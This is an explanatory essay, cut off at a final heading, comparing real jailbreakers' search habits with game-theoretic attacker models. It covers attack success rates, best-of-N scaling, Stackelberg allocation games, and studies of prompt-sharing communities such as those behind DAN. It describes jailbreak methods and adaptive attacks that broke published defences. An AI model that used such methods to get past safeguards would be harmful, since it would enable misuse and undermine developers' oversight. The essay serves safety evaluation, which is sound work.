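# How real jailbreakers search, compared with fully rational attacker models

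## What a jailbreak is and why an evaluator must choose an attacker

A jailbreak is an input, usually text, that gets an AI model to give help its safeguards are meant to prevent, with anything from hate speech to malware and weapons. Jailbreaks spread soon after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. *Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) collected 1,405 that people had shared on Reddit, Discord and prompt-sharing websites over about a year.

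Anyone who tests or defends an AI system has to make assumptions about what attackers want, what they know, what resources they have and how they choose what to try next. An attacker model is a stated set of these assumptions. Game theorists usually assume an attacker who knows the defence and picks the best possible attack on it. Real jailbreakers copy old prompts, improvise, often give up early and sometimes persist for thousands of attempts. Whether an evaluator can ignore that difference depends on what the evaluation is for.

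Safeguards are measures that block misuse. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a set that a hypothetical developer might use. Refusal training teaches the model to decline. An input classifier, a separate AI system, checks each request before it reaches the model, and an output classifier checks the answer before it reaches the user. Other measures work more slowly. The developer suspends and then bans accounts that keep sending suspicious requests, verifies identities so that a banned user cannot simply open a new account, pays people who report jailbreaks, and retrains the models on newly found jailbreaks every 24 hours.

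People disagree about what counts as a jailbreak because safeguards come in layers. In June 2026, shortly after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator posted screenshots of answers on sensitive topics and declared the model "liberated". According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, the company replied that coaxing the model past its refusals does not switch off the separate classifiers that guard against the most dangerous uses. It added that some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only public information. Anthropic was judging its own product, but the distinction between refusals and classifiers is fair, and an evaluator has to state which layers an attack must get past to count as a jailbreak.

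A universal jailbreak is a single jailbreak that works for many different harmful requests. Clymer and colleagues require the method to turn any question into an input that the model answers as if it had no safeguards. The research nonprofit FAR.AI uses a looser threshold in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), where an attack qualifies if it succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain such as cyber attacks. Under either definition, once someone finds a universal jailbreak, other people can copy it without repeating the work.

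Developers use red teams, people or programs that attack a system on request, to find weaknesses before malicious users do. Each red team represents some group of attackers. Clymer and colleagues want its members to be more competent on average than the novices they represent, and at least as well resourced. Choosing a red team, its instructions and its budget therefore means choosing an attacker model, even if no one writes that model down.

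### The same system against different attackers

Red teams often report an attack success rate, the share of attempts or targets on which an attack works. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) points out that the name is misleading, because published rates usually give the fraction of harmful requests on which the attacker eventually succeeded, not the fraction of attacks that worked.

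An evaluator must also decide how to judge success. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested a translation-based attack on three open models. The attack succeeded on 96.0% of requests when any answer without a stock refusal phrase counted as a success, but on only 2.7% when an AI judge scored how specific and convincing the answers were. For one of the models, 31 of the 50 reviewed answers merely translated the request back into English.

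Even with a good judge, the result depends heavily on who attacks. Shen and colleagues replayed their collected prompts against the version of ChatGPT that OpenAI released in November 2023. About 71% of the prompts now worked on fewer than one in ten questions. An evaluator who stopped there would have reported a large improvement. But when they changed a tenth of the words in the most effective prompts, the success rate of those prompts rose from 48% to 86%.

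*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences with adaptive attacks, which an attacker adjusts to the particular defence. Some of the defences target jailbreaks, and others target prompt injection, in which an outsider hides instructions in material that the model reads, such as an email. Most of the original papers had used fixed lists of known attacks or weak, generic search programs, and had reported attack success rates near zero. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. Circuit Breakers, a training method meant to stop jailbreaks, failed on every request in a standard test set.

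Attack results against Spotlighting, a defence against prompt injection that marks trusted text with special delimiters, varied widely with the attacker. A benchmark's fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, while a search program that kept generating and scoring new variants succeeded more than 95% of the time. People in an online red-teaming competition produced 265 successful attacks, but this is a count rather than a rate, so it can't be used to rank them against the program. On a selected subset of scenarios and defences, the program succeeded 69% of the time and the people, taken together, succeeded 100% of the time.

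The cost of a jailbreak also depends on the attacker. FAR.AI estimated what it would cost to find a universal jailbreak for each of four leading models in July 2026. The estimate for Grok 4.5 was $58. The testers found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and put the likely cost above $14,000. These figures assume a low-effort attacker who uses FAR.AI's own toolkit. For some models, attackers with real expertise found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks.

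### One attempt and fifty attempts

Suppose that each attempt on a harmful request has a 2% chance of success, and that the attempts are independent. The chance that 50 attempts all fail is 0.98^50, or about 36%, so the chance of at least one success is about 64%. With a chance *p* per attempt and *K* attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. The same system can therefore have a success rate of 2% per attempt and about 64% per attacker, if each attacker makes 50 attempts.

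Nguyen and colleagues showed the effect on a real model. They sent Llama 2, an older open model from Meta, 50 harmful requests in their original wording, with no jailbreak. One try per request produced no successes. When they sampled 100 answers per request, their AI judge found at least one successful answer for half of the requests.

Comparisons between attacks also mislead when one attack gets more attempts than another. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a paper that reported success rates of 89% for one method and 31% for another, but the first method had 392 attempts per request while the second had only one. They also found that resampling answers to unaltered requests, 50 times each at a very high randomness setting, succeeded on 83% of requests. In an earlier study of the same model, the best of 17 jailbreak methods had reached 88%, though with a somewhat different judge.

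But real attempts are not independent, so the 64% is only a starting point. One reason is that requests differ in difficulty. If 4% of requests can be broken on half of attempts and the other 96% never can, the average success rate per attempt is still 2%, but 50 attempts will break only about 4% of the requests. Reality lies between these extremes. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, describe the spread of success rates with a Beta distribution, a flexible curve over values from 0 to 1 with two parameters, α and β. The share of requests still unbroken after *N* attempts then shrinks roughly in proportion to *N*^−α, much more slowly than if all requests were equally difficult.

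The table applies all three assumptions to the same 2% average. The middle column uses α = 0.4, a value from one of Feng and colleagues' simulations, and β = 19.6, which keeps the average at 2%.

| Attempts per request | Broken if all requests are equally hard | Broken if difficulty varies (Beta) | Broken if 4% are weak and 96% never give way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 50 | 64% | 40% | 4% |
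| 1,000 | nearly 100% | 80% | 4% |

Experiments support the slower curve. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) recounts an earlier finding that the negative logarithm of the average success rate falls as a power of the number of attempts. From 100 attempts per request, Feng and colleagues predicted the success rate at 1,000 attempts to within two percentage points on average, while a simpler extrapolation was off by 12. They also found that the ranking of attacks can change with the number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one attack had a lower success rate than another on a single try but a higher one by the fifteenth.

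Their model still treats the attempts on any one request as independent draws. That assumption fits a program that sends variants in parallel much better than it fits a person. Someone who learns from a refusal has a better chance on the next try, while someone who keeps rewording a bad idea may have almost no chance, however long the session lasts. A ban ends the attempts early, and everyone's odds fall after a patch and rise when a working jailbreak appears on a public forum. Nguyen and colleagues warn that the simple formula may not describe adaptive attacks. Clymer and colleagues avoid it by recording time instead. They build a safeguard evasion cost curve for each red team member, which relates the time that person spends evading safeguards to the number of harmful requests they get fulfilled.

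### Two questions that need different attackers

The worst-case attacker is a suitable model for an evaluator who wants to know whether anyone can break the system at all. This attacker knows the defence and always plays a best response to it, meaning the choice with the highest payoff given what the defender has done. Nasr and colleagues explicitly adopt this model, and they give the attacker plenty of computing power because they want to learn whether a defence works, not how hard it is to break. This is normal practice in computer security, and there is a good case for it with jailbreaks, since a jailbreak that one person discovers can spread to everyone.

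Papers often report the success rate of an attack's strongest variant, but this may understate the worst case. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) accepts that figure as meaningful but points out that different variants may break different requests, so all of them together can succeed on more requests than the strongest one alone.

Asking only whether a system can be broken does little to distinguish one model from another, because the answer has nearly always been yes. The UK AI Security Institute found vulnerabilities in every system it tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. But it also found that, for certain kinds of request, the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart differed 40-fold. The FAR.AI talk *State of Jailbreaks* reports that the time needed to jailbreak a model also varies between providers, from about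 30 minutes for some recent models to about five hours for others.

An evaluator may also want to know how much harm the people who try will do. That depends on how many there are, what they want and how long they keep trying. Clymer and colleagues build their estimate around a novice with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, and count an effort as a misuse attempt only if it takes more than two weeks. They ask experts how much time such people would be willing to spend, add the time lost to safeguards, and compare the expected harm with the harm expected if the AI assistant did not exist.

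A defence that fails the first test can still be worth having by the second. Nasr and colleagues' search program beat three of the four filters they tested more than 90% of the time, but they grant that such filters are useful for stopping unsophisticated or opportunistic attackers. The two tests give more similar results when a single success could be catastrophic, because the most capable person who tries then accounts for most of the expected harm.

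Both questions figured in a public dispute in June 2026, when the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 because of one jailbreak technique. Anthropic responded that no tester had found a universal jailbreak and that perfect resistance was probably beyond any provider. The government was reacting to the existence of a bypass, while Anthropic was arguing about how much the bypass could unlock. Fable 5 returned around the start of July with a new classifier. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reported that the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. That figure covers only one known technique, and figures of this kind did not hold up in 2023 once prompts were slightly reworded.

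Anthropic concluded that the industry needed a consistent way to assess jailbreaks. Its draft severity framework grades them on four things: how far the technique takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many different tasks it works on, how much effort it takes to turn into a real attack, and how easily an attacker could obtain it. In one example, a jailbroken model finds Log4Shell, a notorious software flaw. This would have been serious in December 2021, before other tools could detect the flaw, but it scores zero today because every scanner detects it. When Anthropic later reported no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak for Fable 5.1, it was making a claim about harm, which doesn't rule out any number of less severe jailbreaks.

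### Bounded rationality

To estimate harm, an evaluator needs a model of people who do not always find the best attack. Such people are usually called boundedly rational, which means their choices are limited by information, attention, skill, time or habit and so depart from the best response in systematic ways.

An attacker who is not fully rational can still make sensible choices. Copying a public prompt can be sensible. FAR.AI found that some working jailbreaks used building blocks from public forums and code repositories, which a person could find in about fifteen minutes. Abandoning a well-defended model for a weaker one is also reasonable when the cost of breaking them differs more than a hundredfold. The competitors in Nasr and colleagues' study had limited information about the defences, but as a group they still outperformed the search program. The program was not fully rational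 either, since it missed attacks that people found.

"Patterned" is the important word in the definition because a defender can plan around regular departures from the best attack but could do little with pure noise. If many people start from the same few prompts, or stop after the first refusals, a defender can use that habit, though the plan will work badly if the habit changes. To identify such departures, an evaluator must first work out what the best response would have been.

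## Writing down the fully rational attacker

To work out a best response, an evaluator has to list the attacker's options, put a value on each and specify what each side knows. Game theorists who study security usually do this with a Stackelberg game, in which the defender commits to a plan first and the attacker sees the plan before choosing. These games suit patrols because an attacker can watch the guards before acting. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2014) describes two systems that use them. ARMOR plans police checkpoints and dog patrols at Los Angeles International Airport, and IRIS assigns air marshals to flights.

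### The allocation game

A jailbreaker chooses among attack families, much as the attacker at the airport chooses among terminals. An attack family is a group of attacks of one broad kind that a single defensive measure can cover. The defender has *m* units of coverage to spread over *n* families. A unit might represent engineers' time or a number of mistaken refusals that users will tolerate. Let *c*ᵢ be the probability that the safeguards stop an attack from family *i*. These probabilities add up to at most *m*.

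The defender moves first and sets the coverage. The attacker sees it, works out what each family is worth, and picks the best one. If *R*ᵢ is the attacker's payoff from a successful attack and *P*ᵢ the payoff from one that fails, family *i* is worth

*U*ᵢ(*c*) = *c*ᵢ*P*ᵢ + (1 − *c*ᵢ)*R*ᵢ

Yang, Kiekintveld and colleagues (2013), in *Improving resource allocation strategies against human adversaries in security games*, turned this formula into an online game in which players open one of eight gates while guards protect three of them. In one round, a gate with a 0.59 chance of a guard paid 8 points if unguarded and cost 3 if guarded. It was therefore worth 0.59 × (−3) + 0.41 × 8, or 1.51 points. A fully rational player does this sum for all eight gates and opens the one with the highest result. In symbols, the best response is

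*i**(*c*) = the family *i* with the largest *U*ᵢ(*c*)

The defender can do the same sum, and so can predict the attacker's choice for any coverage. Write *D*ᵢ(*c*) for the defender's own expected payoff when the attack comes from family *i*. The defender's problem is then to

choose *c* to maximise *D*ᵢ(*c*) at *i* = *i**(*c*), with 0 ≤ *c*ᵢ ≤ 1 and Σ*c*ᵢ ≤ *m*

When several families tie for first place, the usual convention is that the attacker picks the one the defender would prefer. Game theorists call the resulting solution a strong Stackelberg equilibrium. The convention is reasonable even though the attacker has no reason to help the defender, because the defender can generally shift a little coverage to make the attacker strictly prefer that family.

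### Why the payoffs even out

If the game is zero-sum, meaning that whatever one player gains, the other loses, the defender only has to minimise a number *k*, subject to *U*ᵢ(*c*) ≤ *k* for every family. At the solution, *k* is the most that any attacker can expect to get.

Suppose one family is worth strictly more to the attacker than any other. The defender can lower the attacker's best payoff by moving a little coverage to this family from another, so the original allocation was not optimal. The defender can keep doing this until the leading families tie. After that, taking coverage from any of them would make it the attacker's best option.

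Setting *U*ᵢ(*c*) equal to *k* and solving for the coverage gives the equation that Kiekintveld, Jain and colleagues (2009), in *Computing optimal randomized resource allocations for massive security games*, use to find the solution:

*c*ᵢ = (*R*ᵢ − *k*) / (*R*ᵢ − *P*ᵢ)

If a failed attack has a payoff of zero, this reduces to 1 − *k*/*R*ᵢ. A family worth twice *k* when uncovered gets coverage of one half, and a family worth four times *k* gets three quarters. Families worth less than *k* get none, because the attacker would not choose them even if they were uncovered. One of Kiekintveld and colleagues' algorithms builds this solution by starting with the most attractive target and adding the others in descending order, raising coverage to keep the attacker's payoffs equal across the included targets, until the coverage runs out.

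Guarding cannot always equalize the attacker's payoffs across targets. In one of Korzhyk and colleagues' examples, the attacker earns 2 from one target even when caught and only 1 from the other when not caught, so no amount of guarding makes them equal. Covering one target may also be tied to covering another. An air marshal who flies out on one route has to fly back on another, and a classifier may affect several kinds of attack at once. Grouping attacks into families that a single measure can cover is meant to avoid this problem, but real safeguards will not always match those families.

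The rule can hold even when the game is not zero-sum. Korzhyk and colleagues assume that more coverage of a target always helps the defender and hurts the attacker, and that a guard can always cover fewer targets than the maximum. They prove that, under these conditions, the defender's best plan still minimises the attacker's best payoff, even if the two sides value the targets differently.

### A conversation as a game tree

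In the allocation game each side moves once, but a jailbreaker in a conversation can adjust after every reply. *A Dynamic Stackelberg Game Framework for Agentic AI Defense Against LLM Jailbreaking* (Han and Zhu, 2025) models this as a tree in which each node is the conversation so far and each branch is a possible next message. The attacker opens with a harmless prompt, a role-play or the set-up for a longer exchange. The AI model accepts, rejects or redirects. The attacker sees the reply and sends a follow-up, and this continues for a fixed number of rounds. A jailbreak scores 1 for the attacker and −1 for the defender, a block reverses those scores, and a safe interaction scores 0 for both.

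The method of solution is to work backwards. In the last round, for each reply the model could give, find the attacker's best follow-up, then choose the reply that leaves the defender best off. This puts a value on every position one round from the end, and the same step then gives values for the round before. If *V*(*h*) is the defender's value after conversation *h*, *a* is the model's reply and BR(*h*, *a*) is the attacker's best follow-up, then

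*V*(*h*) = the maximum over *a* of *V*(*h*, *a*, BR(*h*, *a*))

Han and Zhu call strategies that obey this rule everywhere in the tree a subgame-perfect Stackelberg equilibrium. Because the rule applies even at positions that good play would never reach, neither player can rely on a threat it would have no reason to carry out.

Han and Zhu define this equilibrium but prove no theorem about it. Working backwards solves any finite game of this kind, but that is a general fact about games, not a result about jailbreaking. They assume that both players see the whole conversation, that the game is zero-sum, and that the attacker always has exactly one best follow-up. The last assumption is very unlikely to be true, since there are countless possible prompts and only three possible payoffs, but it matters little because in a zero-sum game the attacker's tied options give the defender the same payoff.

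The payoffs are a bigger problem because the defender gets more for a block than for a harmless conversation. If a refusal counts as a block, a model that refused every request would get the top score. A usable version would have to penalize the defender for turning away legitimate users. It would also have to limit the defender's resources, because this defender has no budget, unlike the one in the allocation game.

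Han and Zhu accept that nobody can write out or solve the full tree for a modern language model. They propose an approximation, the "Purple Agent", which simulates an attacker's possible next moves and steps in early. It explores these moves with a search method borrowed from robot path planning. The July 2025 paper illustrates the idea without testing it, but a later version reports tests on four models. In that version, the agent refuses any prompt too close in meaning to one that has already produced a jailbreak, either in the conversation or in simulation. With 100 queries per run, the stronger of two search programs averaged between 31 and 46 jailbreaks without the defence and between 18 and 27 with it.

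That reduction is useful against those programs, but it falls well short of the equilibrium in the formula. The later version claims only a local equilibrium, in which small changes to a prompt no longer help the attacker much on average. A true best response would have to be chosen from every possible prompt, including ones unlike anything the defender has seen. An attacker who still succeeds 18 times in 100 queries clearly has something left to gain.

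### Five assumptions

The worst-case attacker of jailbreak testing combines five assumptions. The two games share most of them but not all.

In the standard model, which *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* (2019) sets out, the attacker learns through surveillance how likely each target is to be guarded, but cannot see where the guards are today. *Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks* (2026) shows that if the attacker could see each day's arrangement before acting, random coverage would be no better than the best fixed arrangement. This matters for jailbreaks because many safeguards do not vary from day to day. If a classifier misses a certain prompt because of a fixed blind spot, it will miss the same prompt tomorrow, so an attacker who finds the blind spot is in effect like one who can see where the guards are before acting.

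Real attackers may also know much less than this. Korzhyk and colleagues point out that some will attack without observing the defences first, especially when the defences are hard to observe. They prove that, under the conditions described above, the Stackelberg plan is also an equilibrium plan against an attacker who cannot see it. A defender who overestimates the attacker's surveillance therefore need not do worse as a result. But in their experiments this result often failed when the attacker could hit several targets at once, and a jailbreaker can easily try several families.

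The fully rational attacker estimates every chance of success correctly. In Yang and colleagues' game, players could see the guard probabilities on the screen. A jailbreaker has to infer the chances of success from refusals, some of which come from bad luck and some from a method that will never work. The defender needs equally good information about the attacker's payoffs. Korzhyk and colleagues describe the usual assumption, that both sides know all the payoffs, as an approximation at best.

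Payoffs in the allocation game depend only on which family the attacker chooses and whether the safeguards stop the attack, so five minutes of work counts the same as five weeks. A fully rational attacker could also take effort into account. If a modeller subtracts an effort term *e*ᵢ from each *U*ᵢ(*c*), the attacker still picks the option with the highest payoff, now net of effort. The game is then no longer zero-sum, because effort lowers the attacker's payoff without raising the defender's.

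The attacker can try as often as they like. This assumption is in neither the airport game, which allows a single attack, nor Han and Zhu's, which has a fixed number of rounds, and it changes the allocation problem a great deal. If attempts are independent and failure carries no penalty, any attack family with some chance of success will eventually succeed, and stopping 99% of attempts is no better than stopping half. Equalising payoffs then achieves nothing unless the defender can close a family completely. Account bans therefore matter because they penalise failure, which lowers *P*ᵢ, and limit the number of attempts.

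One assumption is that all attackers want the same thing. *Scaling Multi-Objective Security Games Provably via Space Discretization Based Evolutionary Search* (2023) drops this assumption and considers several attackers with different payoffs. Because those attackers do not interfere with one another, researchers often split the problem into separate two-player games, although the defender must use the same coverage plan in all of them. The split suits jailbreakers poorly, because a prompt that one person publishes changes everyone else's options. Han and Zhu keep a single goal and give their attacker a payoff of 1 for any jailbreak, whether it produces an insult or working malware.

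### The case for assuming the worst

Security engineers have long assumed an attacker who knows the design. In 1883, the Dutch linguist August Kerckhoffs published six principles for military ciphers. The second was that a system must not depend on secrecy, so that the enemy can steal it without causing trouble (Petitcolas, 2023, *Kerckhoffs' Principle*). Only the key has to stay secret, and users can change a key. In *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems*, the mathematician Claude Shannon also assumed that the enemy knows the system. He called the assumption "pessimistic and hence safe, but in the long run realistic", because a designer must expect the enemy to work out the system eventually. He compared it to game theory, where the opponent is assumed to discover one's strategy.

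Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder gave further reasons not to rely on secrecy in a 1975 paper that Levchenko (2017) reproduces in *Principles*, a set of lecture slides. If a system doesn't depend on secrecy, many reviewers can examine it without weakening it, and sceptical users can check it themselves. They also thought it unrealistic to keep a widely distributed system secret, and an AI model that anyone can query is about as widely distributed as a system can be. In a footnote they recorded a dissenting view, common among people used to military security, that a secret design may still be worth having because it makes breaking in harder and getting caught more likely. That view deserves some weight with jailbreaks, because an attacker who has to probe for weaknesses may trigger a ban.

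The comparison with ciphers is also imperfect, because full knowledge is a harsher assumption for AI developers than for cryptographers. When an enemy learns how a cipher works, the key still protects the message. Shannon's enemy knows how likely each key is but not which one is in use, much as the airport attacker knows the coverage but not today's patrol. Most safeguards against jailbreaks have no such key. Someone who knows everything about a fixed classifier only has to search for an input that gets past it, which may partly explain why adaptive attacks broke most of the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues tested.

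For any fixed coverage *c*, an attacker who picks family *i* with probability *q*ᵢ has an expected payoff of Σ*q*ᵢ*U*ᵢ(*c*). This is an average of the families' values, so it cannot exceed the largest of them, which is what the best attacker gets. The result is the same whether the *q*ᵢ come from habit, copying or quantal response, in which people choose better options more often but not always. In a zero-sum game the attacker's gain is the defender's loss, so a developer who holds the best attacker to *k* loses at most *k* in expectation to any attacker. The developer needs no data on who the attackers are, and the bound still holds if their habits change.

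This is a strong argument, but it depends on the game being zero-sum. Yang and colleagues warn that a plan designed for perfectly rational attackers may not be robust against people who decide in other ways, and an example from Korzhyk and colleagues shows how. The attacker values three targets equally, while the defender gains 1, 2 or 3 for catching the attacker at the first, second or third target, and nothing for a miss. The Stackelberg plan covers each target a third of the time. This leaves the attacker indifferent, and by the convention that ties break in the defender's favor, he attacks the third target, which gives the defender an expected payoff of 1. If he attacks the first target, the defender's expected payoff is only 1/3. Covering the targets with probabilities 6/11, 3/11 and 2/11 would guarantee the defender an expected payoff of 6/11 whichever target he attacked.

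The bound also covers only the families on the list, and someone has to find the best attack in each. If a red team searches hard and fails, a better attacker might still succeed. In practice, evaluators therefore get only a lower bound on the worst case.

### Frequency, cost and harm

Even a correct bound applies to a single attack. Suppose that people make *N* attacks in a year, that a share *q*ᵢ of them comes from family *i*, and that each success in that family does harm *h*ᵢ. The expected harm is

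*N* × Σ*q*ᵢ(1 − *c*ᵢ)*h*ᵢ

The worst-case calculation replaces the sum with its largest possible value, as if every attacker had chosen the most damaging family, and the result does not depend on *N*. Two systems with the same bound can therefore differ greatly in how much harm people do with them.

Ignoring frequency also affects where the coverage goes. In the model, extra coverage changes neither side's payoff if it goes to a target the attacker would not have chosen anyway, as Kiekintveld and colleagues observe. A developer who followed the model exactly would therefore leave a family uncovered whenever a success there did less harm than *k*, even if thousands of people used that family every day and a simple filter would have stopped most of them.

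Effort drops out of the model for a similar reason. If effort doesn't matter to the attacker, a safeguard that lengthens the work from ten minutes to ten hours counts as no improvement as long as the attack still succeeds. But the extra hours may persuade most people to give up, which would affect *N*.

The calculation includes harm only if the modeller builds it into the payoffs. The allocation game allows this because each family has its own *R*ᵢ, but families group attacks by method rather than by goal. The same role-play might elicit either an offensive joke or help with a weapon.

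A textbook by Hailperin (2005) recommends spending on security in proportion to the reduction in risk, which means weighing cost, likelihood of failure and consequences of failure together. He admits that this is harder for computer systems than for fire insurance, because an insurer has a good estimate of the loss from a fire, while the consequences of a weak computer system may be hard to predict or to express in money. Schneider, in *Schneider on Security*, advises settling on the threats before designing any defences, because designing the defences first risks a system that "defends against the wrong adversary". He treats better-resourced attackers as generally more dangerous, but adds that motivation can make up for a lack of funding. The game itself doesn't determine *N* or the *q*ᵢ, so an evaluator who wants them has to study the people who write and share jailbreaks.

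## Studying how jailbreak communities find and share prompts

Researchers have learned about jailbreakers by interviewing them, collecting the prompts they post, watching volunteers attempt a jailbreak and searching through chat logs. Most of this evidence dates from 2022 to 2024. Its success rates are out of date because developers have since replaced the models, but the jailbreakers' habits may have lasted longer. A few sources from 2025 and 2026 help check whether those habits have lasted.

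### Why people do it

For *Summon a Demon and Bind It*, Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023) interviewed 28 people for about an hour each in December 2022 and January 2023, just after ChatGPT came out. They approached the most active people in online discussions of jailbreaking and asked each interviewee to suggest others. The group included professors, software engineers, an artist and someone who did inventory at a cannabis farm. The researchers also asked interviewees to attack a model live on a shared screen, because people can often show a skill they cannot describe.

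Most of the 28 attacked models for fun, and many were curious about what the models would do. "Does it need a purpose? It's just fun!" one said. Another described a kind of trance in which they lost an hour or two to something they had not meant to try. Many were also worried about the technology. One wanted people to see how quickly a model's restrictions broke down against a clever opponent. Some did this work professionally or hoped to be hired to do it, and many mentioned the attention it brought. One had posted a ChatGPT parody that about 100,000 people saw.

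These motives change the payoffs in an attacker model. One interviewee asked for a fight between two fictional characters, got a story in which they discussed their feelings, and enjoyed it more than the fight. This would count as a failed attack in the allocation game, even though the attacker was happy with the result. Someone who plays for fun may also prefer an untried idea to a prompt that works every time, which a defender would not predict from success rates alone.

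Inie and colleagues describe the activity as non-malicious, but their study can't show that malicious jailbreakers are rare. They recruited people who shared their methods openly, and they admit that participants were unlikely to confess to a crime. They report opinions in broad terms instead of exact counts, using "most" for more than 14 people and "many" for between 7 and 13. The sample is mostly male, partly because only four of the twelve non-male practitioners they approached agreed to talk. The interviews are good evidence of the range of motives, but they don't reliably show how common each one is.

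*Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (Grosse and Ebert, 2025) reports a mid-2024 survey of 906 ordinary users in the UK, all of whom used a chatbot at least once a week. Of these, 231 had tried to get an answer that the chatbot had first refused to give, about half of them only once. They did so to test boundaries (129 people), for entertainment (121) or to get specific information (120), and some gave more than one reason.

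Since about a third of UK adults used a chatbot weekly, the survey suggests that nearly one adult in ten had tried to get past a refusal by 2024. That is a very large *N*, but most of it has little to do with harm. The question also covers more than jailbreaks, because chatbots sometimes refuse innocent requests. One respondent said the chatbot had misunderstood. An evaluator who counted all 231 as attackers would greatly overestimate the threat, though self-reports may miss the people with the worst intentions.

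### How they choose what to try next

Several people Inie and colleagues interviewed compared jailbreaking to magic or alchemy. One described mixing things together without knowing why they work, "throwing stuff at a wall, seeing what sticks", and rejected the word "toolbox" because people know what a tool does before they use it. Inie and colleagues call this outlook an alchemist mindset. They count 35 techniques that people used with this mindset, from changing the language or format of a request to persuasion, role-play and invented worlds.

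Interviewees rarely planned an attack. They tried a prompt, read the reply, guessed what had gone wrong and changed the prompt. When that stopped working, they could ask the model for another answer or start a new conversation, since a long exchange tends to pull later answers in the same direction. One interviewee stressed the value of snap judgments about which techniques would work.

A few people were more systematic. One interviewee listed 10 or 20 angles of attack, crossed them with a list of sensitive subjects, and worked through the grid. Another kept a spreadsheet of scores for different models. But most had no structured way to record their prompts or the answers (one described their notes as "a jumbled mess"), although many thought they should have one.

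Jailbreakers who don't keep records have trouble estimating a method's chance of success, which leads to two mistakes that a fully rational attacker never makes. The first is dropping a useful method too early. Suppose a method works on one try in 20 and the tries are independent. The chance that the first five tries all fail is 0.95^5, or about 77%, so someone who drops a method after five refusals will usually drop this one. The second is overrating a poor method because the first try happened to work.

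Poor record-keeping is more reasonable than it sounds, because the target kept changing. During the two months of the study, interviewees saw methods stop working from one week to the next, so a careful log from December may have been of little use by late January.

Outside the professional teams, most interviewees spent between 15 minutes and an afternoon on an attack, or occasionally a day if they meant to write about it. They stopped when the output was "good enough". Economists call this satisficing, which means accepting the first option that clears some bar instead of looking for the best one. The attacker in the allocation game never settles, but an attacker who took the time spent searching into account would also stop at some point. It is unclear from the interviews whether people stopped too soon by that standard.

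### Copying and the archive of shared prompts

Jailbreakers rely heavily on one another's ideas. One person interviewed by Inie and colleagues estimated that the active core was about a dozen people on Twitter, who swapped ideas in group chats and built on them as actors do in improvised comedy. Professionals also drew on other jailbreakers' methods. One team started with an attack framework from academic research, then went back to what "literally every Twitter user" had been doing.

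Shen and colleagues studied this exchange on a larger scale. Their 1,405 jailbreaks came from a collection of 15,140 prompts that people had posted between December 2022 and December 2023. They sorted the jailbreaks into 131 "communities", which are groups of similar prompts rather than groups of people, so one person's prompts can fall into several communities, and a community can include prompts from people who have never met. They linked two prompts if the wording was similar enough, measured by how many single-character edits would turn one into the other, and then used a program to pick out the densely linked groups.

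About nine in ten of these groups contained fewer than nine prompts. On average, these small groups lasted 42 days and involved two accounts, while the larger ones lasted 208 days and involved 24 accounts. The oldest and most widespread group consisted of variants of a role-play prompt called DAN, short for "do anything now", which first appeared on Reddit in January 2023.

Persistence was just as uneven. Of the 803 accounts that posted jailbreaks, 632 did so only once, while 28 kept producing them for more than 100 days. Those 28 accounts, 3.5% of the total, averaged nine prompts each and produced roughly 18% of all the prompts. The most prolific, a Discord account, refined and shared 36 jailbreaks over 250 days and moved on to newer models as they came out. An average over all 803 accounts would not accurately describe either the one-time posters or the persistent ones.

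Someone who only wanted a working jailbreak in 2023 had little reason to invent one. Shen and colleagues found five prompts that succeeded on at least 95% of attempts against both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the earliest had been online for more than 240 days. The hard part was picking the right prompt from hundreds. Their tests show how well popularity would have guided that choice, before and after OpenAI updated GPT-3.5 in November 2023.

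| Share of attempts that succeeded | March 2023 version | November 2023 version |
|---|---|---|
| Average, prompts from the 11 largest groups | 69% | 10% |
| Average, sample of prompts from other groups | 64% | 16% |
| Best prompts from the 11 largest groups | nearly 100% | 48% |
| Best prompts from other groups | 100% | 87% |

Before the update, it made sense to copy prompts from the big groups. About two thirds of the prompts tested from those groups worked more than 80% of the time, compared with 39% of the others. After the update, the obscure prompts did better. The new version refused even to add 1 and 1 when the question was placed inside an old jailbreak, so Shen and colleagues suspect that OpenAI had added a safeguard that detected the prompts themselves. If so, copying made attackers easier to stop, because OpenAI could read the same forums.

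Other habits were harder to justify. On FlowGPT, a website where users had to say which model a prompt was for, 90% of the jailbreaks were for GPT-3.5 and under 3% were for GPT-4, although jailbreaks worked equally often on both models in Shen and colleagues' tests. GPT-3.5 was free, which probably explains much of the gap. Jailbreak prompts were also about one and a half times as long as ordinary ones, although Shen and colleagues found no statistically significant link between a jailbreak's length and its success.

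An archive of posts is not enough to determine how people search, because it omits almost every failed attempt and everything people kept private. Someone who posted once may have been trying for weeks beforehand. Researchers who want to simulate how people choose among posted prompts therefore have to make assumptions. For instance, *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) assumes that novices pick prompts in proportion to their votes, while experienced users pick those gaining votes fastest. These assumptions are plausible, but nobody had observed how users made these choices.

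### Ninety-two people with the same task

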